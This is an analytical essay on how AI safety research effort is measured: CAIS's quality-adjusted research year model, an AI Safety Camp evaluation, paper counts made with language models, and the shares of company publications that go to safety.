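One researcher can thus be worth 5 or 15 times as much as the same colleague, depending on who else is around. A survey of employers measures the ratio at their organisations at the time, so a funder can't learn from it what the ratio would be after a few hundred more juniors had joined the field.

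After an earlier round of 31 interviews in 2024, a MATS staff member similarly estimated that a manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 more researchers and is responsible for about half of the team's output. That makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 researchers, but only if the organisation couldn't have hired those people otherwise. The interviewees often asked for a mix of people, such as 50 to run experiments, 10 to manage them and one or two to come up with new research directions.

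The field currently looks more like the case with too few supervisors. The student behind the career calculator cites MATS figures of 1.8-fold annual growth in applications but only 1.25-fold growth in the number of people who go on to work in research. This doesn't prove that mentors are the constraint, since some of the extra applicants may be weaker. MATS Research also describes the 2025 interviews as a summary of impressions, and some large organisations blamed internal limits on headcount instead. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotes of a shortage of leaders and founders but no systematic data.

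The comparison of A and B also left out mentors' time. A's juniors belong to a mentored programme, but the table lists no mentors. If each junior takes up a tenth of a senior's time, as in the model, then A uses two senior-years on top of its 20 juniors. One senior would then have to count for almost seven juniors, not four, before B's total exceeded A's.

AI tools may be pushing the ratio up. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because seniors notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to value research taste more, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. If they are right, a weight estimated from 2024 survey answers will soon understate what seniors contribute,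 and agendas that depend on large numbers of juniors will look bigger than they are.

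## Quality-adjusted research years: the Center for AI Safety's model

How much a year of research counts depends on what the researcher works on and when, as well as on their experience and talent. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a model that turns all of these differences into multipliers and combines them in one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). The model is the most explicit attempt so far to weight research labour in AI safety.

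CAIS runs programmes that bring people into AI safety, such as courses, prizes and workshops, and it wanted the unit to compare how much research they yield per dollar. It chose weighted research years because they are closer to things people can check, such as how many students attend a course and what they go on to study. Estimating how far each programme lowers the risk of human extinction would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. However, the unit leaves out work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. CAIS calls the analysis a starting point for discussion and does not necessarily endorse the numbers in full.

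### Seven conditions and a product

The Center for AI Safety defines one QARY as a year of research that meets seven conditions:

1. It consists of 2,000 hours of work (50 weeks of 40 hours).
2. A research scientist does it.
3. The scientist has average ability for the machine learning research community.
4. The topic is as relevant as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.
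5. The scientist is at the peak of their career productivity.
6. The research happens now.
7. The scientist stays in the AI profession.

A year of work that departs from one of these conditions gets a multiplier. The multipliers for role, ability and relevance are exchange rates. If CAIS would give up ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on another topic, all else equal, that topic has a relevance of 10. CAIS gives scientists a role multiplier of 1, professors 10, and engineers and PhD students 0.1, so one professor counts as much as a hundred engineers.

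CAIS adds up the weighted research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt, from year 0 to year 60

CAIS treats role and ability as constant over a career, so they stand outside the integral, while everything inside can change from year to year. A programme's benefit is the difference between the total with the programme and the total without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

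The simplest case in the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is a hypothetical $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which makes the role weight 0.02. They graduate in two years and then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Their productivity stays at its peak throughout, and future work is not discounted. Without the programme, they would have done work irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

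### From 300 guests to 150 research years

The calculations for the real programmes take more steps. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives its highest score to a social event on machine learning safety at the NeurIPS conference. The event cost $5,200, about $15 per guest. The guest count is CAIS's rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes.

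The calculation starts by assuming, as a placeholder, that every guest does research for another 60 years and that the event raises the average relevance of that research by 0.01, as if one guest in a hundred had switched from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. That gives 0.6 QARYs per guest and 180 in total, which implies about 300 guests.

The role weights raise the total to 400 because many of the guests were professors. The average weight must be about 2.2, roughly what you would get if one guest in seven were a professor and the rest were scientists.

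The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then replaces the placeholder with its own estimate of how much the event changed people's research. A reader who went through its code found that average relevance rises from 0.206 to 0.257. This increase is about five times the placeholder, so the total rises to 2,100.

The remaining factors are career productivity, the chance of staying in AI and the time discount, which together reduce the total by a factor of 14. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the discount, since 60 years of steady research discounted at 20% a year are worth about 4.5 years of research today. The final total is 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million.

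The same reader was surprised that a social could produce half a research year per guest. The total seems less strange given that the event would produce about 150 QARYs if one or two of the 300 guests switched for good from an irrelevant topic to one that CAIS rates at 10, and nobody else changed anything. It is possible that one or two would switch, but also that nobody would and the event would produce nothing.

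CAIS admits that its method for estimating these changes is not robust, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Even that comparison would probably fail for a social event, because more than one or two researchers in 300 change topic in an ordinary year, which would make CAIS's estimate hard to distinguish from zero.

### The results per $1 million

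The Center for AI Safety compares its programmes with two baselines in which a funder simply pays a talented researcher to work on trojans. Trojans are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model and triggered by a secret signal.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for selected high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (a summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
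| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social scores about 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship, almost entirely because it costs less per person. The Center for AI Safety's figures imply that Atlas had room for roughly 110 students at about $80,000 each, around 5,000 times the cost of a guest at the social. The estimated benefit per person is similar, at about 0.4 QARYs for a fellow and 0.5 for a guest. Anyone who thinks that ten days with a selected teenager change more than an evening with a professor has reason enough to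 distrust the ranking.

The Atlas figure is also among the least certain. CAIS asked the fellowship's organisers about the inputs, but they were too busy, so CAIS tried to err on the side of optimism. Atlas was a general rationality programme with some AI safety content, and the model credits it only for safety research.

The last column is an average for one budget, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar. At $5,200 each, $1 million would pay for 192 socials, but there are far too few big machine learning conferences to host them. CAIS accepts that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

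Its workshop figures give a better idea of marginal return. The actual workshop cost $110,000 and produced 360 QARYs, while a hypothetical version with $75,000 less prize money would produce 250. The extra $75,000 therefore bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, compared with 7,000 for the cheaper version. The marginal rate is still above both baselines, but less than half the 3,300 in the table.

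### What a year of delay costs

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) assumes that research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. After eight years, about the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, a research year is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.17 of one today, so it takes about six to match one current year. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, 0.23 of a future year would be enough. The value of the same future PhD's work differs by a factor of about 26 between the two assumptions. At a 30% discount, which CAIS also considers plausible, matching one current year would take about 17 future years instead of six.

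CAIS's main argument for the discount is that young research topics often grow exponentially. A good researcher who joins a field of three people changes its direction far more than one who joins a field of 300. CAIS also considers it plausible that interpretability would have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. Shorter timelines to advanced AI would raise the discount.

Suppose the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working in the same area. If the field grows by 25% a year, that value falls by 20% a year, which is the discount rate CAIS uses for everything. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical safety staff, 21%, would give a discount of 17%. On this assumption, CAIS's rate is about right for the field as a whole but not for each agenda. A new topic whose staff doubles every year would need a discount of 50%, and one that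 has stopped growing would need none.

The main counterargument is that the most useful safety research may require more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. CAIS anticipated this objection, arguing that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking in 2023, so researchers could study these problems without waiting. It added that work on benchmarks would remain useful even if later systems were built differently. But it conceded that some topics, including power-seeking, would become more relevant as models turned into agents. This is hard to reconcile with a single discount rate, because research on a topic that gains relevance quickly enough could be worth more next year than now.

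The choice of discount rate matters most when comparing programmes for students with programmes for people who already do research. Before CAIS applies the discount and the other career factors, undergraduate stipends score 18,000 per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge scores 5,500. Afterwards, the stipends score 340 and the challenge 390. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks joint last at very low discount rates and first at very high ones, because some of its members are already doing PhDs.

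### Readers' objections

Several readers questioned the inputs. One could not see how paying a single scientist for one year could produce more than 80 research years. Another worked out most of the answer, and a reply from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed it. The baseline scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which CAIS rates at 10, so the year is multiplied by 100. Discounting within the year and productivity just below the peak reduce this to 84. For the PhD student, the reply gave a rough calculation: 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for role × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount = 12.5. More exact inputs would bring that to 8.4, close to the published 8.7.

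The calculation is therefore sound, given the inputs. The high baseline also makes CAIS's own programmes look less cost-effective by comparison. If the baseline assumed a scientist of average ability, it would drop to about 17 QARYs per $1 million. Undergraduate stipends would then be 20 times as cost-effective as direct funding instead of twice, and the student group would go from slightly less cost-effective than direct funding to eight times as cost-effective. So whether a funder should pay for stipends or for scientists depends heavily on whether it can find a scientist with ten times the average ability for $500,000.

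The source of the ability weights therefore matters, and readers asked about it. CAIS gives the average Atlas participant a weight of about 1.1, undergraduates in the student group 1, PhD students in that group 1.5, and MLSS students 0.9. Participants in the professional programmes all get 1. In a footnote, CAIS accepts that researchers' ability might vary by several orders of magnitude once their publications are known, but says that nobody could be nearly so confident beforehand. That uncertainty agrees with the evidence on how hard it is to pick researchers, and explains why the students' weights are so close together. It doesn't explain the baseline's weight of 10, which assumes a funder that reliably picks unusually productive people. One reader found every ability setting in the code at 1 and asked where the 10 came from.

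Another question was about the role weights, and the reply defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students on the grounds that few students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. Both arguments are weak, because the rarity of scientists doesn't show that each does ten times as much, and citations accumulate over a career. The employers and community leaders who compared senior and junior hires usually arrived at a ratio of four or five to one. CAIS did test making the gap between scientists and other roles about three times larger or smaller. Among the student programmes, only the student group's score changed by a factor of three or more.

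The most damaging objections concern the treatment effect, which is how much a programme changes what people work on. A reader who examined the code for the social traced the increase in relevance to one line, which seemed to assume that 103 people each gained 0.2. The code then divided by 400 guests, although other settings implied an average of 312. If that is a mistake, correcting it would raise the social's score by more than a quarter. The larger question was where the 103 and the 0.2 came from.

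Another reader asked the same about the workshop and the social together. One of the modellers said that CAIS had asked people who knew the programmes first-hand what they believed participants worked on before and after, and had then multiplied the answers by its own relevance weights. The modeller called this "far from a perfect process" and said that later versions should survey the participants themselves. But the modeller also said that the ranking did not depend much on these estimates, because they differed between programmes only by a factor of about 2. The cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20, and the average role weight by about 7.

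The reader objected that the ranking would surely change if workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, and that it wasn't obvious why the effects should be so similar. This seems right, because costs and job titles determine the ranking only if all three events have small effects of about the same size, as CAIS's informants believed. Nobody had measured those effects, which are the main thing a funder would want to know before choosing between a social and a prize.

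### Relevance weights assume the answer

A hypothetical prize shows how much the relevance weights can affect the model's results. The Center for AI Safety imagined a contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in awards and a different topic, power aversion, which is research on AI systems that avoid seeking power. CAIS gives this topic a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojans, and keeps the assumption that 2% of contenders' later research shifts to the prize topic. In the model, the imagined contest produces 490 QARYs for $50,000, while the real one produced 26 for $65,000. The imagined contest produces nearly 19 times as many QARYs mainly because CAIS considers power aversion ten times as relevant as trojans.

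CAIS describes the relevance of different topics as unsettled, and estimates that choosing between two plausible views could change the results by a factor of more than 1,000. The model's code is public, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them.

Including relevance is reasonable for CAIS's own purpose, because an organisation that wants to steer researchers towards useful topics has to decide which topics are useful. But it is circular to measure how much effort each agenda receives in QARYs and then use the result to choose between agendas, because the weights already depend on a judgement about which agenda matters most.

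If the 20 juniors in invented agenda A count as PhD students and the 5 seniors in invented agenda B count as scientists, CAIS's role weights give A 2 weighted researchers and B 5. If A studies trojans and B studies adversarial robustness, A's total rises to 20, giving it four times as much "effort" as B. If they swap topics, A's total is 2 and B's is 50, although the same 25 people work the same hours in both cases.

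The problem is worse if the funder puts the next dollar where the least effort has gone. A single average scientist working on power aversion counts as 100 QARYs a year, while 50 such scientists working on adversarial robustness count as 50 QARYs. The topic with one researcher would look twice as crowded as the topic with 50. Topics that CAIS considers more important would appear less neglected, so the funder's money would go to topics that CAIS thinks matter less.

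The remedy is to set every relevance weight to 1 when measuring effort. The funder can account for relevance at the next stage, when it multiplies the progress one more researcher would make by the value of that progress. The progress one more researcher would make depends on how many people already work on the agenda, so estimating it requires a count that relevance has not inflated. CAIS's relevance weights can't substitute for that estimate, because they don't fall as more people join a topic.

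### Later uses, and a simpler measure for AI Safety Camp

CAIS wrote in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate its programmes. The QARY has had little visible use since. In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism linked to CAIS's analysis of student programmes in a post seeking a co-founder for a new organisation to support AI safety groups. The Pennsylvania student's career calculator also counts "quality-adjusted" years, but does not weight them by role or topic.

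A closer comparison is the January 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Holton and Yagudin of the research firm Arb Research. The camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The assessment starts from a similar formula, in which a field's productivity equals the number of researchers × their effort × their productivity × how well the field matches them to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a short camp probably can't change the other factors for long. Holton and Yagudin therefore counted new researchers and left out quality, which they considered too difficult to assess.

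To find out how many researchers the camp had produced, they looked up 101 people who had attended three of the earlier camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8, or 7.9% of the 101. They also surveyed participants from all camps. Of the 24 who replied, four (17%) called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, that is 1.6% of all 249 participants. The final estimate was that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise would not have, and Holton was 70% confident in that range.

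Based on about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, Holton and Yagudin estimate that each new researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000. Their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000, compared with about $80,000 to fund an existing safety researcher for a year. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and commented on it before publication, and Yagudin had attended the camp, although Holton investigated independently.

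The obvious weakness of this measure is that it counts someone who publishes one weak paper as much as someone who founds a research group. But the assessors looked up each person's career, and a sceptic can check the 8 names. CAIS, by contrast, based its treatment effects on the opinions of people who knew the programmes.

When a reader mentioned the CAIS model, Holton called the QARY "very similar" to his own measure and tried a conversion. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted, discounted years of work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. He thought this was close to CAIS's figure for MLSS, but that figure is 19. CAIS's figure for the undergraduate stipends is much closer to 333.

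A commenter replied that 333 was far too optimistic, because CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% discount even an endless career adds up to only five present-day years. Holton then discounted ten years of work to 4.5, counted only the half of the new researchers he assumed would become scientists, and got about 75. He added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that figure, to a little under 40. Together, these changes in assumptions cut the camp's score by a factor of almost nine, without any new information about the camp. Holton's conversion also doesn't weight research by topic. If the new researchers all worked on something that CAIS rates at 10, the score would go back up to nearly 400.

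## Counting papers: 55,794 conference papers and a 2025 review of agendas

Holton and Yagudin could check what AI Safety Camp's participants went on to do because researchers' papers are public. Language models are now cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of abstracts. Two recent counts break AI safety research down by topic, and their ratios of interpretability to control differ by a factor of eight. Control is the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers.

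### How a language model sorted the papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to give each paper one of four labels based on its title and abstract: AI safety (work on frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Each safety paper also received one of 17 subdomain labels and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper.

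| Year | Safety share | Labelled as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. The yearly count grew 111-fold, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. NeurIPS 2026 hadn't taken place yet, so the full count for that year will be higher. The share should change less, because it is similar at all three conferences.

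Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The remaining subdomains have at most 55 papers each. Control has 9, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, have 5.

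These totals depend on a boundary that the team calls fuzzy, and the largest subdomain lies next to it. A paper that explains why a model made a prediction could count as interpretability, which the team includes in safety, or as explainable AI, which it doesn't. The team published its instructions to the model that classified the papers, along with that model's reasoning on every paper, so a sceptic can redo the count, but the post gives no error rate.

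In 2019 the model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so it wrongly included at most 0.33% of that year's papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The error rate may well be higher in 2026, since many more papers are now about language models and use safety vocabulary in their abstracts, but it would have to be more than twelve times higher for mistakes to make up half of the 999. Most of the growth is therefore probably real, at least in the sense that many more papers fit the definition. The yearly figures don't put an upper limit on how many safety papers the model missed.

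Others who count safety papers have also had to decide for themselves which papers qualify. No authoritative definition of AI safety research exists, according to *How we define AI safety tools* from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University. ETO had staff label articles as safety-focused or not, refined its definition over several rounds, and built a classifier from the labels. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety research, admits that its relevance scores produce false positives and false negatives.

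The conference study also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where its team says a large part of safety research appears. The team advises readers to treat the figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the safety field itself.

For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers, collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read about 3,000 that seemed clearly to be about AI safety. The database has since grown to almost 4,000 papers. It isn't limited to three conferences, but it favours topics close to the original 350, and because it follows citations it under-represents blog posts. After a reader commented, the compiler found that it had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal, and lacked two papers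 from the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. This kind of count therefore misses some work even in interpretability, the most visible agenda at conferences.

### Papers grew much faster than staff

Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744 a year. Over the same period, McAleese's count of technical safety staff rose from 300 to about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Papers per FTE rose from 0.16 to 1.2, as if each researcher had become almost eight times as productive.

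A better explanation is that most of the papers come from people whom McAleese didn't count. The conference study's team searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, 150 (16%) had such a link. Across all years, about 600 of 2,300 did, which implies about a third before 2026. The team thinks its search misses around a tenth of affiliations, so these shares are somewhat too low, but a constant undercount wouldn't produce the fall.

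Dividing only those 150 linked papers by McAleese's 600 FTEs gives 0.25 papers per FTE, compared with 1.2 when we count every safety paper. The two figures cover different years, and the lower one leaves out NeurIPS 2026, but most of the difference comes from whose papers we include. Papers per person means little unless the headcount covers the same people who wrote the papers.

Another advantage of counting papers is that conference proceedings include the university researchers whom McAleese's list mostly misses. A funder who relied on the list alone would think some topics were much less crowded than they are.

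It is harder to say whether the extra papers amount to much alignment research. The compiler of the Claude database thought most of its papers were not substantive, and blamed a university system that rewards novelty and citations more than reducing the risk of catastrophe. That is one newcomer's impression after about a month in the field. But the conference study's team made a compatible suggestion, that funders should now try to improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work instead of only increasing the number of papers and people.

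### Interpretability against control

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into about 70 agendas. For each one, it lists outputs from the year to 30 November 2025, some of the people involved and, in most cases, an estimate of FTEs. Outputs include blog and forum posts as well as papers. According to the *Methodology* page on the review's website, the team gathered links from preprints, forums, newsletters and conference pages, used a language model to filter and sort them, and then went through the results by hand. The review includes about 700 of more than 2,000 links. The team says it lacks specialist expertise in almost all of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

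The review's page on interpretability, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, has 14 agendas with between 3 and 44 outputs each, 202 in total. Control has 22. The two sources therefore give very different ratios of interpretability to control:

- Conference papers, 2019 to 2026: 657 ÷ 9 = 73
- Arb Research's listed outputs, one year: 202 ÷ 22 = 9.2

Much of the gap may come from the categories. The conference study puts each paper in one subdomain, and 53 papers are in a separate subdomain for monitoring. Monitoring is a large part of control, because an untrusted model is only safe to use if something catches its sabotage. If all 53 papers counted as control, the ratio would fall from 73 to 10.6. Arb Research also has a separate agenda for monitoring the reasoning that models write down, with 17 outputs, and adding those to control lowers its ratio to 5.2. The two sources would then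 differ by a factor of two instead of eight. Some monitoring papers surely have little to do with control, so this correction goes too far, but the original ratio is fragile anyway, because its denominator is only 9 and moving nine more papers into control would halve it.

Arb Research also defines interpretability broadly, and admits that the section "isn't very conceptually clean". It includes work on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, on comparing neural networks with human brains, and on lie detectors, some of which don't use the model's internals. Without those three agendas, the ratio drops from 9.2 to 7.9.

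Interpretability has had more years than control to accumulate papers, but this explains only part of the difference in their counts. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 2,113 date from 2024 or later. Even if all 215 earlier papers had been about interpretability, removing them would leave 442 interpretability papers, or 49 for each control paper. The earlier papers were not all about interpretability, since adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtook it only in 2023.

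Some of the remaining gap probably reflects where people publish. For the control agenda, Arb Research names Redwood Research (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these is a university, and their staff don't need conference papers to get a degree or tenure. Many interpretability agendas, by contrast, have academic groups among their listed funders.

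Staff estimates are too imprecise to determine which ratio is closer to the truth. Arb Research puts control at 5 to 50 FTEs, and its figures for the 14 interpretability agendas total 384 to 934. Interpretability could therefore have 8 to 187 times as many FTEs as control, a range that includes both 9 and 73.

Even the lower total of 384 is more than three times the 122 FTEs that McAleese counted for interpretability. McAleese left out many academics, but Arb Research must also be counting some people more than once. Its entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability both give 30 to 60 FTEs, and their lists of names begin with the same seven people, including Anthropic's chief executive, who presumably spends little time on either kind of research.

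### Six outputs from three people, and six from over a hundred

Agendas with the same number of outputs in the review can have very different numbers of staff. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned, has six listed outputs. Inference-time safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that block harmful requests and answers while a model is in use, also have six. Counting papers would make the two agendas look equal, but Arb Research estimates that the first has 3 FTEs and the second has 100 or more.

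| Agenda | Outputs in a year | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.4–4.4 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts) | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse engineering (working out a model's internal algorithms) | 33 | 100–200 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100 or more | 0.6 or less |
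| Inference-time safeguards | 6 | 100 or more | 0.06 or less |

On these figures, someone working on the learning-theoretic agenda produces at least 33 times as many outputs as someone working on safeguards. Most of that difference could come from which outputs were counted. The conference study found 199 safeguards papers, about 64 of which would date from 2025 if they were spread over the years like safety papers in general. Using 64 papers instead of 6 raises the safeguards figure to as much as 0.64 per FTE and cuts the gap to about threefold. The original 0.06 is likely too low, but 0.64 is likely too high because academics not counted in Arb Research's estimate probably wrote many of those papers.

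Arb Research warns that a paper or researcher's absence from its review is not strong evidence that they don't matter. The length of its lists also depends on how hard the team looked. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while the team estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have grown to only 360 in 2025, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search.

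The team also lets the same work appear under several agendas, which helps readers who look up one agenda but makes the totals unreliable. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on whether models would act against the company that uses them, appears at least four times, once under Anthropic, once under tests for scheming, and twice under red-teaming. Within interpretability, at least three works appear under two agendas. Removing those duplicates leaves 199 outputs, so the ratio of interpretability to control hardly changes, but duplicates would matter more for a small agenda.

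The outputs also differ in size. One of the six for the learning-theoretic agenda is a page that collects all posts on a topic on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The list for capability evaluations includes a funder's call for proposals. Heuristic explanations, an agenda that aims for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, has five outputs, one of which is David Matolcsi's post on the obstacles the agenda faces.

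Some entries were wrong when the review came out. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, reported that all three titles listed for that agenda seemed to have been invented by a language model, although the links led to real work. A listed critique had neither a real title nor a working address. The review now has the correct titles. The count stayed at three, but no one had caught the mistake in a manual pass or in a draft review by ten friends of the team.

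The staff figures are even rougher. For the learning-theoretic agenda, the estimate of 3 matches the number of people named, which is probably as accurate as these estimates get. For control, the top of the range is ten times the bottom. With a range that wide, we can't tell whether an agenda with 22 outputs has one of the highest rates of output per person in the field or an unremarkable one.

### Why some agendas publish more per person

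Even with perfect lists and exact staff numbers, outputs per person would differ between agendas because their publication norms differ.

Theoretical work can look unproductive or productive depending on whether forum posts count. Agent foundations, which studies concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, has 27 conference papers in eight years, while Arb Research lists ten outputs in one year, several of them forum posts. A theorist may publish a half-finished idea after a few days or work on a proof for years without publishing anything. The learning-theoretic agenda has 2 outputs per FTE partly because posts count. If only formal papers counted, its rate would be about 1 or less.

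Many safety researchers at companies produce something other than papers. Arb Research estimates that over 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through training, and that most of them are on the companies' post-training teams. The two iterative alignment agendas, one for the initial training and one for what follows, have 18 outputs in total, or less than 0.04 per FTE. These teams mainly produce models. With each model release, OpenAI also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safety measures. Arb Research says that these cards now run to 60 pages and contain a large amount of OpenAI's public safety work, but each card would count as at most one output.

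Work on benchmarks and attacks tends to produce papers quickly. Someone with a new way of tricking models into giving harmful answers can often test it on existing models without training anything, and every new model is a new target. Conference reviewers can easily compare the resulting success rate with earlier work. Red-teaming has the most outputs in Arb Research's review, 57, and together with adversarial robustness it makes up a quarter of the safety papers at conferences. An agenda whose experiments take a year will produce fewer papers for the same hours of work.

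Other work isn't public. Arb Research describes Coordinal Research, Workshop Labs and Conjecture's "cognitive software" agenda as active but found no public technical output from them that year, so a paper count would put their effort at zero. Arb Research tries to include early and hard-to-describe work but admits that it mostly captures work on problems "you can write a paper on already".

Paper counts also underestimate the effort going into new agendas. Researchers have to define the problem and build tools before they have results, and conference review adds several more months, so papers at a conference in early 2026 mostly report work from 2025. If an agenda doubles its staff every year, its paper count can easily lag behind its true size by a factor of two. Tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring all started from almost nothing in the conference data, so the summed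 totals understate their share of today's effort.

A funder could correct for all this by dividing each agenda's paper count by its usual number of papers per FTE. Calculating that ratio requires a staff count, which makes the estimate unnecessary until the count is out of date, so the correction is mainly useful between staff surveys. If an agenda had 20 FTEs and 10 papers two years ago and has 15 papers now, 30 FTEs is a reasonable guess, provided its publication norms haven't changed.

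### What three companies publish

Secrecy distorts paper counts most when they are used to estimate how much of a company's research goes to safety. Finke tried to estimate this share from the companies' own websites in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026). Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. A Google language model used the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

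The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall very robust and concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the safety company. But Finke also thought it possible that Anthropic's share of safety work hadn't changed and that its product teams had begun to publish more.

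The figures cover different things, such as posts on a company's front page and entries in a paper index. Finke also thought OpenAI had a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. A reader of the forum version pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. The omission could explain part of the fall if Anthropic had moved more of its safety posts there over time.

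Three counts of the same companies put them in three different orders:

| | All research items, Finke | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety outputs in a year, Arb Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 74 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 86 | 51 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | 107 | 14 |

Anthropic has the fewest conference papers but the most outputs in Arb Research's list, which includes what companies publish on their own sites. OpenAI has more safety papers at three conferences than Finke found posts on its blog on all subjects, so the blog must omit much of OpenAI's published research.

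The conference column also depends on how the study assigns credit. It includes every paper with at least one author from the company. If only the organisation that led the work gets credit, Google DeepMind's total falls from 107 to 42, behind the MATS mentoring programme (48) and Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46). The study credits MATS more generously, counting a paper even if the authors mention the programme only in the acknowledgements. Finke suggested weighting outputs by the number of authors, which would at least distinguish a solo post from a paper with thirty names. Weighting them by quality is harder. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* was meant to include safety researchers' scores for each paper, but its compiler gave up because scorers would be hard to find.

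Another reader objected that better data of this kind wouldn't help. Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models and is free to publish it, which lowers the safety share of its publications. All three companies withhold most of their work on making language models more capable. The reader argued that the important measure is how much of the research on frontier language models goes to safety, and publications can't show that. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share research that helps improve frontier models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

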